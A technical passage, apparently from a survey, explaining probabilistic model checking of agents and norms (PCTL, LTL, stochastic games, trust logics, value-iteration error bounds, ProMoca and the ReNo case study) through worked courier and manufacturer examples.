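The operator R gives the expected value. If the merchant always hires B, the expected cost c satisfies c = 2 + 0.3c, so c = 2/0.7 ≈ 2.86. Hiring A costs 5. The query `R{"cost"}min=? [ F "settled" ]` adds up the cost until the parcel has either arrived or disappeared, and returns the minimum, 2.86. With "delivered" in place of "settled", it would return infinity, because every courier sometimes loses the parcel. According to PRISM's manual, the expected cost of reaching a target is infinite if the system may fail to reach it.

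An expected cost also does not show how much the cost varies. Courier B brings the parcel back twice with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and in that case the merchant who always hires B pays at least 6.

For an agent that never stops, the total cost usually grows without limit, so a long-run average is more useful. Suppose an internet provider's connection fails with probability 0.01 in each hour that it is online, and comes back with probability 0.5 in each hour that it is down. In the long run it is online for 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01) ≈ 98 per cent of the time. The formula `S>=0.95 [ "online" ]` is therefore true, although the probability that the connection stays online forever, `G "online"`, is 0. If the provider can choose when to send a technician, the model is an MDP. PRISM's S operator does not cover MDPs, but the modeller can use Storm's long-run average operator, `LRA`.

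### What LTL and PCTL can each express

LTL can combine several events on the same run. For a robot that has to visit two offices, the formula is:

```
P>=0.95 [ (F "office1") & (F "office2") ]
```

PCTL can only bound the probability of reaching each office separately. If the robot reaches each office with probability 0.95, the probability that it reaches both could be anywhere from 0.9 to 0.95. Similarly, in the engine contract, the probability of meeting each monthly service commitment did not determine the probability of meeting them all for the full year.

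Some LTL formulas that PCTL's grammar excludes do have a substitute. In a finite Markov chain, the probability that payments never stop for good is at least 0.8 exactly when this PCTL formula is true:

```
P>=0.8 [ F P>=1 [ G P>=1 [ F "paid" ] ] ]
```

It means that, with probability at least 0.8, the system reaches a state after which another payment is always certain to follow.

PCTL can describe how likely an agent is to succeed from a point partway through a run, which LTL cannot. Suppose two merchants each keep a parcel for a day and then deliver it with probability 0.5. One decides by tossing a coin at the end of the day, while the other tosses it at the start and keeps the result secret. An observer sees the same sequences of events with the same probabilities, so every LTL formula has the same probability for both merchants. But the formula `P>=1 [ X P>=0.5 [ F "delivered" ] ]` is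 true only of the merchant who tosses late, because after an early toss the parcel is already certain to arrive or certain not to. Nested formulas are therefore the right choice for someone who has to rely on an agent throughout a run, and they can also express requirements on recovery after a violation.

In an MDP, the inner P operator also covers all strategies, starting again from the state where it is evaluated. A nested formula with lower bounds therefore means that the agent's prospects stay good whatever it does, which is stronger than saying that it can keep them good.

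### Trading compliance against cost

Courier A is more reliable and courier B is cheaper, so no strategy is best on both counts:

| Strategy | Probability of delivery | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| always B | 0.857 | 2.86 |
| B once, then A if the parcel comes back | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| A at once | 0.9 | 5.00 |

Suppose that the customer requires a delivery probability of at least 0.88. The merchant can find the cheapest way to meet this threshold with a query that combines two objectives:

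```
multi(R{"cost"}min=? [ C ], P>=0.88 [ F "delivered" ])
```

Here `C` is the total cost over the whole run. According to PRISM's *Multi-objective properties*, such a query is about whether a suitable strategy exists. It therefore has an answer here, 4.0, even though `P>=0.88 [ F "delivered" ]` is false on its own.

The merchant achieves this cost by hiring A with probability 8/15 and otherwise using B, repeatedly if necessary. The probability of delivery is 8/15 × 0.9 + 7/15 × 6/7 = 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88, and the expected cost is 8/15 × 5 + 7/15 × 20/7 = 4.0. Without randomizing, he would have to pay 5, because hiring A at once is the only deterministic strategy that reaches 0.88.

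The tool can also compute the whole Pareto curve, which consists of the combinations where one objective can improve only at the expense of the other. In this example it is a straight line:

expected cost = 50 × probability of delivery − 40.

Each additional percentage point of reliability costs 0.5, so the merchant should always hire A if a successful delivery is worth more than 50 to him, and always hire B if it is worth less. He has a reason to mix the two only if someone else imposes a threshold in between.

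It is less clear whether the customer should accept the mixture. If the toss selects B, that customer's parcel arrives with probability 0.857, below the agreed 0.88. A company that sends thousands of parcels a year may regard the average as the right measure, but someone expecting a single parcel probably will not. The customer could require a delivery probability of at least 0.88 whatever the outcome of the toss, but the merchant would then have to hire A every time.

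Similar trade-offs arise in robotics. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes used multi-objective model checking to generate controllers for a mobile robot. These controllers guarantee a known probability that the robot completes its task in time. The robot also tries to achieve optional goals without breaking that guarantee.

### What an agent can guarantee against others

An MDP treats all open choices alike, whoever makes them. Suppose courier B can now choose between a van and a bicycle. By van, it delivers with probability 0.95 and loses the parcel with probability 0.05. By bicycle, it has the same probabilities as before. In an MDP, the maximum probability of delivery is 0.95, because a single strategy covers both the merchant's choice to hire B and B's choice to take the van, even though the merchant does not control which vehicle B takes.

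A stochastic game assigns each choice to a player. In a turn-based game, exactly one player chooses in each state. Šimaitis (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, presents a logic for such games called rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards) and a tool that checks it, PRISM-games, which extends PRISM. A formula begins with a coalition, a group of players who act together, in double angle brackets:

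```
<<merchant>> P>=0.88 [ F "delivered" ]
```

This is true if the merchant has a strategy that delivers the parcel with probability at least 0.88, whatever courier B does. The formula is true here, because the merchant can hire A. The different queries give the following results:

| Query | Answer | Assumption about courier B |
|---|---|---|
| `Pmin=? [ F "delivered" ]` | 0.857 | the merchant and B both work against delivery |
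| `<<merchant>> Pmax=? [ F "delivered" ]` | 0.9 | B works against the merchant |
| `<<merchant,courierB>> Pmax=? [ F "delivered" ]` | 0.95 | B cooperates with the merchant |

The middle row fits the word "can" in ProMoca's definition of goal satisfaction better than the minimum or maximum probability of an MDP.

The additional precision makes the computation harder. Parker notes that the best probability of reaching a goal can be computed in polynomial time for an MDP, whereas the corresponding problem for turn-based games is in NP ∩ co-NP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. The proof is the coalition's strategy if the coalition can meet the threshold, and the opponents' strategy if it cannot. Fixing either strategy leaves only an MDP to check. Finding the strategy may take much longer, but Parker reports that repeated approximation works well on large games in practice. Combining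 several objectives is harder still, and Šimaitis showed that even simple combinations are considerably more difficult to check in games than in MDPs.

Game models can reveal problems that appear only when agents act selfishly. Parker describes a protocol in which households use randomness to spread out their demand for electricity. Analysis showed that the protocol had weaknesses when some participants acted selfishly, and that a simple incentive scheme reduced the problem.

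### Equilibria for agents that are not strict opponents

In rPATL, everyone outside the coalition is an opponent. This is the right assumption for an attacker, but it is too pessimistic for two robots that have to pass each other in a corridor, since neither gains from blocking the other. In such cases PRISM-games can look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy:

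```
<<robot1:robot2>>max=? ( P[ F "goal1" ] + P[ F "goal2" ] )
```

There may be several equilibria, and this query selects one with the highest sum of the two probabilities. The sum does not show how the robots share the benefit. For example, probabilities of 1 and 0.5 have the same sum as 0.75 and 0.75. PRISM-games can also select the equilibrium with the smallest difference between the two robots' probabilities.

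An equilibrium is a weaker basis for relying on an agent than an rPATL guarantee. It gives the other robot no reason to deviate, but if that robot deviates anyway, because of a fault or because its real aims differ from those in the model, the first robot may not reach its goal.

### Commitments and knowledge

Some logics have operators for what agents owe or know. In *Model checking probabilistic social commitments for intelligent agent communication*, Sultan, Bentahar and El-Menshawy (2014) made commitments an operator of the logic and translated the resulting formulas into PCTL, so that PRISM could check them. Related work by the same group treats knowledge in a similar way. In ProMoca, by contrast, a commitment is a set of labels such as "active" and "fulfilled".

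An agent is usually said to know that something is true if it is true in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Probabilistic versions instead use the probability that it is true, given what the agent has observed. Suppose that a customer knows that the merchant always hires courier B and has made two delivery attempts, but sees only that no parcel has come. The parcel is lost with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13 and back in the shop with probability 0.09, so the customer's probability that it is lost is 0.13/0.22 ≈ 0.59. The merchant can see whether the parcel is in the shop, so he knows whether it is lost. A contract could therefore require him to notify the customer once he knows that the parcel is lost.

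Such properties are hard to check because what an agent knows can depend on everything it has observed so far. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (2015) shows that no algorithm can solve some versions of the problem in general, even though the underlying model is a finite Markov chain. Limited knowledge also affects what an agent can achieve. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a robot on a small grid that cannot tell two of the squares apart. If it always reacts in the same way to what it sees, its probability of reaching the goal while avoiding a hazard is 0. If it remembers its earlier moves, it can try to go east twice before turning south, which makes it more likely to turn on the right square. The exact problem is undecidable for models of this kind without a time limit, so PRISM computes lower and upper bounds.

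### Trust

An agent deciding whether to rely on another needs some idea of the other's intentions. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, illustrate this with a game between Alice, who has 10 dollars, and Bob, who has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the combined 15 dollars into 40 and either splits the money equally or keeps it all. In the Nash equilibrium Alice keeps her 10 dollars, although both would have 20 if she invested and Bob shared. The paper notes that experience with real people has not confirmed this prediction.

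Huang and colleagues therefore extend PCTL with operators for beliefs, goals and intentions, and define three kinds of trust:

- **Competence:** Alice believes that Bob is able to do the task.
- **Disposition:** she believes that he is willing to do it.
- **Dependence:** she believes that she needs him for it, or is at least better off relying on him.

The beliefs are probabilities, so a formula can state that Alice will eventually trust Bob to at least a given degree.

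The courier with the van shows why it helps to separate ability from willingness. Courier B is able to deliver with probability 0.95, but the merchant does not know whether it will take the van. Let q be his probability that it will. If he hires B and falls back on A when the parcel comes back, the probability of delivery is

0.95q + 0.87(1 − q) = 0.87 + 0.08q.

This is better than hiring A immediately if q is greater than 0.375. The rPATL query for the merchant alone allows for q = 0, and the query for the two together corresponds to q = 1. A logic of trust covers the values in between.

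In general, no algorithm can check these trust formulas, because beliefs depend on the whole history. Strong restrictions make the problem manageable. For example, Huang and colleagues show that if agents never change their goals or intentions, the system reduces to a Markov chain and the PCTL-based version of the logic can be checked in polynomial time. But trust often matters most for agents whose goals or intentions do change, and this restriction excludes them.

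### Ranking violations by severity

ProMoca uses the same threshold for every commitment, although some violations do far more damage than others. In *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues rank norms by severity, without requiring every pair to be comparable. They prefer this to giving each violation a cost because, they argue, penalties are a poor measure of severity. If a robbery typically brings six months in prison and a murder 25 years, it doesn't follow that one murder is as bad as 50 robberies.

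The example is a sea-guard team of a patrol boat, a helicopter and a drone. The drone should monitor a restricted area, and if it does not, the helicopter should. If an unauthorised boat enters, one of the three should intercept it, and if none does, one should report it. The drone should also not reveal its location. The norms to intercept and to report matter most, followed by the helicopter's norm to monitor in the drone's place. The drone's norms to monitor the area and not to reveal its location matter least.

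The ranking changes which situations count as worse. In one situation, the drone monitors the area and the team reports the intruder but does not intercept it, which violates one norm. In another, the helicopter monitors the area while the drone intercepts the intruder and so reveals its location, which violates two. The first situation is worse when severity is taken into account, even though it involves fewer violations.

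Gasparini and colleagues sort all possible situations into levels, from full compliance at level 1 to the violation of every norm at level 15, and encode the levels in a PRISM model. A query can then establish whether the team can reach its goal without ever committing a violation of a given severity:

```
E [ severity_O3 U ( goal_state & severity_O3 ) ]
```

The operator E means that at least one path satisfies the formula, and `severity_O3` is true in situations that rank better than any failure to intercept.

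The paper uses no probabilities in its queries but suggests adding them. Situations in which the team neither intercepts nor reports the intruder begin at level 10, so `P<=0.01 [ F ideality_level>=10 ]` would limit the risk of this gravest failure to one per cent, while a separate formula could allow a higher risk of minor failures. The method also ranks norms only individually, so it cannot express that two moderate violations are serious when they happen together.

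### A catalogue of properties for language-model agents

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, list 30 temporal properties for systems of agents built on language models. Sixteen concern the host agent, which receives a user's request, divides it into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents and tools. The other 14 concern the life cycle of a sub-task, including waiting, retries and cancellation. Some examples are:

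| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every request eventually receives a response. | AG(request → AF response) |
| The host agent calls only agents and tools that have passed validation. | AG(call → validated) |
| Every sub-task eventually ends in completion, a final error or cancellation. | AG(created → AF(completed ∨ error ∨ cancelled)) |
| It is always possible to reach a response. | EF response |

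The letter A means "on every path" and E means "on some path". The last formula is weaker than its description, because it is true if a response is possible from the start, even if the system can later enter a state from which it can never respond. The formula for "always possible" is AG EF response.

None of the 30 properties contains a probability. This suits the rule about validation, because the host agent's own code can enforce it on every run. It suits the rule about responses less well, because a response may depend on an outside service. A single path on which the service never answers makes the formula false, however improbable that path is. Allegrini and colleagues include separate properties which require outside agents and tools always to answer, but a real service cannot promise this. A version with a probability and a deadline would be more realistic:

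```
P>=0.99 [ G ( "request" => F<=20 "response" ) ]
```

For a system that handles requests indefinitely, the modeller would need a nested formula instead, as with the merchant's daily payments. In either case, someone would have to estimate how often each agent and tool fails. The catalogue requires no such estimates, but it cannot distinguish a system that fails once in a million requests from one that fails on every second request.

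### Obligations that no one has made precise

All of these logics depend on labels, and someone has to decide in which states each label is true. This is easy for "delivered" but hard for an obligation to take reasonable care or to act in the user's interest. A modeller can substitute something precise, for example by treating a merchant as careful if he switches to courier A after one failed attempt. The model checker then computes the probability that he switches, but the merchant and the customer, or a court, still have to decide whether switching amounts to reasonable care.

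The same problem affects the properties for language-model agents. The label "response" is true whether the answer is right, wrong or useless, so a host agent that answers every request with an apology satisfies the first formula in the table. The label "validated" means that an agent or tool has passed checks, including an assessment of its behaviour. Allegrini and colleagues assume that a correct validation module carries out these checks, but the formula would still be true if the checks were too lenient to detect a malicious agent.

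## How a model checker computes the probability

Once the modeller has written the model, the labels and the formula, the tool checks the formula automatically. It mostly computes how likely the system is to reach a given set of target states, such as those labelled "delivered". Tools also check many other properties, including compliance, by turning them into this problem.

### Building the states and settling the certain cases

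The tool starts from the initial state, follows every command whose guard is true, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The model therefore contains only states that a run can reach. The 2015 method of Günay and colleagues builds its model this way. Their later paper on ProMoca instead describes creating one state for every combination of variable values, including combinations that never occur.

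The tool then looks for states where the probability is exactly 0 or 1. This step depends only on which moves are possible, not on how probable they are. For the minimum probability, the procedure given by Forejt and colleagues starts with the set of target states and keeps adding every state in which each available action has some chance of leading into the set. From any state left over, some strategy avoids the target forever, so the minimum probability there is 0.

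In the model of the merchant with two couriers, the target is "delivered". The set of states that can reach the target includes the one in which the merchant has the parcel, because either courier may deliver it, but excludes "lost". The probability is therefore 1 at "delivered" and 0 at "lost", and only the probability at the merchant's state needs calculating.

Now suppose the merchant can also keep the parcel in the shop for another day. This action, "wait", leads only back to the shop, so the shop no longer joins the set. The minimum probability of delivery is then 0, which is correct because a merchant who waits forever never delivers.

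### The equation for the minimum probability

Let x(s) be the minimum probability of reaching a target from state s. It satisfies:

```
x(s) = 1                                     if s is a target
x(s) = 0                                     if some strategy avoids the targets forever
x(s) = min over a of  Σ P(s,a,s') · x(s')    otherwise
```

Here a ranges over the actions available in s, and the sum runs over all possible next states s'. The last line means that the strategy picks the action with the worst prospects, and that the prospects of an action are the average of the next states' values, weighted by their probabilities. For the merchant without the option of waiting, the equation is

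x = min(0.9, 0.6 + 0.3x),

and its only solution is x = 6/7 ≈ 0.857.

The tool has to find the zeros first, because otherwise the equations can have many solutions. With "wait" added, for example, the last line alone would give x = min(x, 0.9, 0.6 + 0.3x), and every number from 0 to 6/7 solves this. Forejt and colleagues note that the equations have exactly one solution once the tool has set the zeros. For the maximum probability, "max" replaces "min", and the right answer is the smallest solution.

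### Three ways to solve it

**Value iteration** starts with 0 for every state that is not a target and applies the equation repeatedly. For the merchant, the first round gives min(0.9, 0.6 + 0.3 × 0) = 0.6 and the second gives min(0.9, 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.78. The next values are 0.834, 0.8502 and 0.8551, approaching 0.8571. The value after n rounds is the minimum probability of delivery within n steps.

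**Linear programming** treats the equation as an optimisation problem. The tool looks for the largest x that satisfies x ≤ 0.9 and x ≤ 0.6 + 0.3x. The second condition gives x ≤ 6/7, so the answer is 6/7. With more states, the problem has one variable for each undecided state and one condition for each action, and the tool maximises the sum of the variables.

**Policy iteration** improves a strategy step by step. Suppose it starts with "always hire A", which delivers with probability 0.9. Hiring B once and then A would give 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87, which is lower, so the tool switches to B. "Always hire B" gives 0.857, and hiring A would not lower this, so the search stops. The search always ends because a finite model has only finitely many memoryless strategies without coin-tossing, and one of them always attains the minimum.

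Linear programming is the only one of the three methods known to take polynomial time, but value iteration is usually faster in practice. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) compared Storm, which used value iteration, with a tool based on linear programming and a third tool that explores only part of the model. Storm was fastest on all benchmarks but one.

Value iteration takes much longer when runs can remain undecided for a long time. In measurements by Forejt and colleagues, it took 70,681 rounds and 369 seconds on a 166,016-state model of a consensus protocol, but 118 rounds and 3.5 seconds on a model of a network protocol with almost nine times as many states.

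Value iteration also works for stochastic games. In a turn-based game, the tool takes the maximum in the coalition's states and the minimum in the opponents' states. Parker explains that if the players move at the same time, the tool must solve a small matrix game for each state in every round, and the best strategies may involve random choices.

### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration approaches the answer but may never reach it, so the tool usually stops when the values change by less than some small amount between rounds. Suppose the merchant's customer requires a delivery probability of at least 0.856, and the tool stops when the change falls below 0.005. When the value rises from 0.8502 to 0.8551, the change is 0.0049, so the tool stops and reports that the merchant fails, even though the true value of 0.8571 meets the requirement.

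The error can be large even when the last change is small. If each try returns the system to the same state with probability r, the remaining error is r/(1 − r) times the last change. For courier B, r is 0.3, so the error is less than half of the last change. For a courier who brought the parcel back with probability 0.999, the error would be 999 times the last change.

Because the values rise from 0, stopping early gives a probability that is too low. The tool can then wrongly reject a lower bound on the probability of a good outcome, which errs on the side of caution, but it can also wrongly accept an upper bound on the probability of a bad one. For example, the merchant's maximum probability of losing the parcel is 1/7 ≈ 0.1429, and value iteration approaches it through 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and 0.1417. With the same stopping rule, the tool would stop at 0.1417 and wrongly accept `P<=0.142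 [ F "lost" ]`.

Quatmann and Katoen (2018) showed in *Sound Value Iteration* that the error can be large even with a much stricter rule. They ran PRISM and Storm with a stopping limit of one millionth on a five-state model whose true probability was 0.75. Both tools returned 0.7248, so comparing their results would not have revealed the error.

### Bounding the error from both sides

Interval iteration runs the calculation twice, once from below and once from above. The upper run starts with 1 for every undecided state. Since the true value always lies between the two, the tool knows how large the error can be. For the merchant the bounds are:

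| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.834 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 0.8502 | 0.8583 |
| 5 | 0.8551 | 0.8575 |
| 6 | 0.8565 | 0.8572 |

After round 5, the threshold of 0.856 still lies between the bounds, so the tool has to continue. After round 6, both bounds are above it, and the merchant passes.

The upper run can get stuck if the system can loop. If the merchant can wait, the upper bound on his maximum probability of delivery stays at 1 forever, because waiting always appears to preserve that value. The cause is an end component, a set of states that some strategy can keep the system in forever, visiting each state again and again. Tools solve this by merging each end component into a single state and keeping only the actions that lead out of it. Here this removes "wait", and the upper bound falls to the correct value of 0.9.

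Interval iteration can be slow. On the five-state model, it needed about 300,000 rounds in both tools. Quatmann and Katoen's own method, sound value iteration, also tracks the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps, and uses it to estimate what is still missing. For a merchant who always hires B, the parcel arrives in the first step with probability 0.6 and is back in the shop with probability 0.3. The method then computes

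0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6/(1 − 0.3) = 0.857,

which is exact after a single step, because there is only one undecided state. With several undecided states, the method uses the smallest and largest such ratios as bounds. It was about 20 per cent faster than interval iteration on average. It also needs no starting value for the upper bound, which is useful for expected costs, because a cost has no natural ceiling the way a probability has 1.

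The most thorough recent comparison is by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*. They ran Storm and a second model checker, mcsta, on 80 problems, 71 of which had a known answer, and counted a result as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1 per cent. The comparison includes optimistic value iteration, which guesses an upper bound from the lower one and then checks the guess. These are some of the results for Storm:

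| Method | Solved, no error found | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain value iteration | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| interval iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| optimistic value iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| linear programming (Gurobi solver) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| value iteration with exact fractions | 25 | 0 | 55 |

Plain value iteration was the fastest method, but about one in 16 of its answers was wrong. The methods with error bounds solved slightly more problems and made no detected errors in Storm. Their guarantees hold only if the program implements them correctly, and in mcsta the same kinds of method gave between 2 and 13 wrong answers, which Hartmanns and colleagues attribute at least partly to bugs in its handling of end components.

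Methods that are exact in theory can also give wrong answers, because most programs round their numbers. Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of models in which an agent moves along a chain of states and often falls back to the start. The true minimum and maximum probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. On a chain of length 20, plain value iteration returned 0.247 and 0.500 in both tools. On long enough chains, policy iteration and every linear-programming solver that used rounded numbers were also wrong, usually returning about 1/2 for both probabilities. Hartmanns and colleagues recommend value iteration, especially the optimistic kind, as a default, but found no method that was best on every model. When a compliance result is close to the threshold, a method with error bounds is worth the extra time.

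### Checking PCTL from the inside out

When a PCTL formula contains several P operators, the tool starts with the innermost one, finds all the states where it is true, and treats the result as a new label. Take the nested compliance formula:

```
P>=1 [ G ( "activated" => P>=0.95 [ F ( "fulfilled" | "released" ) ] ) ]
```

The tool first computes the minimum probability of fulfilment or release from every state and marks the states where it is at least 0.95. It then checks whether the system can reach an unmarked "activated" state. Each P operator needs one calculation over the model, so the total work grows linearly with the length of the formula and polynomially with the number of states. A step bound of k takes k rounds of value iteration, with no error from stopping the iteration early.

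Numerical errors matter more in nested formulas. If the inner probability is 0.951 but the tool computes 0.949, the tool wrongly leaves the state unmarked. An error of only 0.002 then changes the outer result from true to false.

### Turning an LTL formula into an automaton

The compliance formula `G ( "active" => F ( "fulfilled" | "released" ) )` has one temporal operator inside another, so the tool cannot simply look for target states. It first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of a run step by step and always has exactly one next state. For compliance, two states are enough:

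- **clear**: the agent currently owes nothing. The automaton starts here.
- **owing**: the commitment has become active, and neither fulfilment nor release has followed yet.

The automaton moves from clear to owing when it reads "active", and back when it reads "fulfilled" or "released". A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in the clear state infinitely often. Otherwise, the automaton eventually stays in the owing state forever.

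Other formulas need a more general condition. The formula `F G "online"`, which means that the connection eventually stays up for good, requires the run to visit the "offline" state only finitely often. A Rabin automaton covers both kinds of requirement. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014) defines its acceptance condition as a list of pairs of sets (M, N). A run is accepted if, for at least one pair, it visits M infinitely often and N only finitely often.

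The tool then combines the automaton with the MDP. Each state of this product pairs a state of the MDP with a state of the automaton. The agent's choices and the probabilities stay the same, since the automaton only updates its state in response to what happens in the MDP. If the merchant owes the parcel from the start, the product has three reachable states: (shop, owing), (delivered, clear) and (lost, owing).

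Under any strategy, a run of a finite MDP eventually stays in an end component with probability 1 and visits all of that component's states infinitely often. The acceptance condition depends only on this last part of the run. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore states that the maximum probability of satisfying the formula equals the maximum probability of ending up in an accepting end component. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), which uses the same reduction for an agent under norms, explains that once the agent has entered such a component, it can ensure that the condition is met. The methods above can solve the resulting problem of reaching target states.

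Compliance requires the minimum probability of satisfying the formula, which the tool can compute by subtracting the maximum probability of breaking it from 1. The merchant breaks the formula by ending up in (lost, owing), which has a maximum probability of 1/7, so his compliance probability is 6/7. If he can also wait, he can stay in (shop, owing) forever, so his compliance probability is 0.

The subtraction also turns the underestimate from early stopping into an overestimate. Value iteration stops at 0.1417 for the probability of breaking the formula, so the tool reports a compliance probability of 0.8583 instead of 0.8571. It would therefore wrongly pass the merchant at a threshold of 0.858.

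### How the cost grows with the formula

The automaton can be much larger than the formula. According to *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025), a formula of length n gives a Rabin automaton with up to 2^(2^O(n)) states. For illustration, 2^(2^n) is 16 for n = 2, 65,536 for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5. Kwiatkowska and colleagues accordingly give the complexity of checking an MDP against PRISM's full logic, which includes LTL, as doubly exponential in the formula and polynomial in the size of the MDP.

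For requirements on agents, this worst case is rarely the main problem. The compliance formula needs only two automaton states, so the product has at most twice as many states as the model. Combining requirements can add many more states. In the engine contract, checking the twelve monthly service commitments separately takes twelve small automata. The automaton for a single formula covering all twelve has to record which commitments are outstanding, which allows up to 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. The tool needs to build only the combinations that occur, though, and these are few if each commitment ends before the next becomes active.

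The time needed for the remaining steps depends mainly on the size of the product. *Automata with Generalized Rabin Pairs for Probabilistic Model Checking and LTL Synthesis* (2013) reports that the simplest and most common algorithm for finding end components takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. The paper proposes a more flexible acceptance condition that allows smaller automata, and therefore a smaller product.

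### ProMoca's printed algorithm

ProMoca follows the same general plan, with a Rabin automaton and a product, but the algorithm Günay and colleagues publish for computing the minimum probability is incomplete. The algorithm gives each target state the value 1 and works backwards. For each state that can lead to a target, it computes the value of every action, each time keeping the smaller of that value and the state's current value. It then moves to the states that lead to those states, and stops when no states are left.

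The algorithm does not specify the old value of a state that it has not yet visited. If this value is 0, the minimum stays at 0, and every agent that does not start in a target state fails. If it is 1 for all states, the state "lost" keeps the value 1, because the backward search from "delivered" never reaches it. Both couriers then appear to deliver with certainty, and the merchant's probability comes out as 1. The right choice is 0 for states from which some strategy can avoid the targets forever and 1 for the other states. The merchant's value then falls through 0.87, 0.861 and 0.8583 towards 0.857.

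The stopping rule works only if the model has no cycles on the way to the targets. The 2015 version of the algorithm used final states as targets, so it could stop for a protocol that never returns to an earlier state. ProMoca's agents run forever, so its models always contain cycles. For example, the state "delivered" leads back to itself, so the algorithm never runs out of earlier states to visit.

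The choice of targets is a more serious problem. The paper takes the "accept states" of the Rabin automaton as targets, but a Rabin automaton accepts a run because of what happens infinitely often, not because the run reaches a certain state once. In the compliance automaton, the state to visit infinitely often is "clear", and every agent starts there, before any commitment is active. Read literally, the algorithm would give every agent a compliance probability of 1. (The formula for earlier states also contains a slip: it defines the states that follow s, not those that lead to it. The 2015 paper has it right.)

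A correct version for compliance would work as follows:

1. Find the end components of the product in which the automaton stays in "owing" forever.
2. Give these states the value 1, and give 0 to every state that cannot reach them.
3. Compute lower and upper bounds on the maximum probability of reaching them, merging other end components where necessary.
4. Subtract the bounds from 1, and stop once both are on the same side of the threshold.

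The actual program must differ from the printed version, because it finished on models with cycles. Günay and colleagues built it on an existing toolkit, PAT, which has its own LTL checking and may well handle these steps correctly. But the paper reports only running times for its experiments, so readers cannot check whether ProMoca and PRISM computed the same probabilities.

### Why a failed property has no single counterexample

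When an ordinary model checker finds that a requirement fails, it returns a counterexample, usually a single run that breaks the requirement. One run in which the parcel disappears refutes "the parcel never gets lost", but not `P>=0.88 [ F "delivered" ]`, which allows delivery to fail with a probability of up to 0.12.

A counterexample to the formula consists of a strategy and a set of failing runs whose total probability is above 0.12. If the merchant always hires B, the parcel gets lost on the first try with probability 0.1 and on the second with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. These two runs are enough, since their total probability is 0.13. At a threshold of 0.86, the total has to exceed 0.14, which takes four runs. The number of runs needed keeps growing as the threshold gets closer to the true value of 6/7. A requirement that the probability be strictly greater than 6/7 also fails, but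 no finite set of runs can prove it, because it takes all of the infinitely many failing runs to reach a total of 1/7.

Günay and colleagues cite several proposals from 2009 for defining counterexamples in probabilistic model checking, but ProMoca does not generate counterexamples. A simpler kind of evidence is the strategy that produces the worst result, because the user can examine the Markov chain it induces.

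Ties between actions can cause errors in extracting this strategy. Suppose again that the merchant can wait, and that the tool is computing the strategy most likely to lose the parcel. Waiting one more day and then hiring B has the same probability of loss, 1/7, as hiring B now. If the tool broke this tie by choosing "wait", it would return a strategy in which the merchant waits forever and never loses the parcel. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by changing the chosen action only when the new one is strictly better.

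A list of failing runs is often more useful than the probability alone, because it shows what to fix. When the engine manufacturer has to order parts from the first supplier, the service is on time with probability 0.942, which is below a threshold of 0.95. The probability that the supplier and the service are both late is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The probability that the supplier is on time but the service is still late is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Most of the risk comes from late parts, so the manufacturer would gain far more from keeping parts in stock than from working faster when they arrive on time.

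## A case study with hand-built models: two manufacturers under pollution rules

When a system fails a requirement, its designer can change the rules or the available actions and check again. ReNo, short for "Resilience via Norms", is a framework for doing this with agents that are free to break the rules. Mahala and colleagues demonstrate it on two textile companies that make protective equipment for a hospital. CompanyNear is close to a city and CompanyFar is further away. A regulator limits their pollution, which the model measures in parts per million (ppm). Four norms apply:

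- Each company commits to the hospital to produce at least 100 units.
- The regulator prohibits CompanyNear from letting pollution reach 60 ppm.
- The regulator prohibits CompanyFar from letting it reach 80 ppm. The limit is higher because fewer people live nearby.

A norm binds one agent to another, whereas a requirement describes what the stakeholders want from the system as a whole. Here they want a probability of at least 0.75 that the system produces 200 units within six steps, with pollution no higher than 70 ppm until then.

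Each company has three actions:

| Action | Units produced | Pollution per new unit |
|---|---|---|
| low output | 50 to 100 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| high output | 80 to 120 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| do nothing | 0 | 0 |

### How the norms change the companies' choices

ReNo makes an action more likely the better it fits the norms, but does not forbid any action. For each action a and norm n, it computes a score sat(a, n) between 0 and 1, the chance that this action alone meets what remains of the norm's target. Each norm has a weight w, and a higher weight makes violations less likely. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to the product of w^sat(a, n) over all the norms that apply to the company.

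Suppose that it is CompanyNear's turn, that 60 units already exist and that pollution is at 20 ppm. The commitment then requires another 40 units, and the prohibition leaves room for another 40 ppm. Low output adds between 10 and 40 ppm, and high output adds between 40 and 84. With w = 4 for both norms, the choice looks like this:

| Action | Score for the commitment | Score for the prohibition | Product | Probability |
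|---|---|---|---|---|
| low output | 1 | 1 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2/3 |
| high output | 1 | 0 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1/6 |
| do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1/6 |

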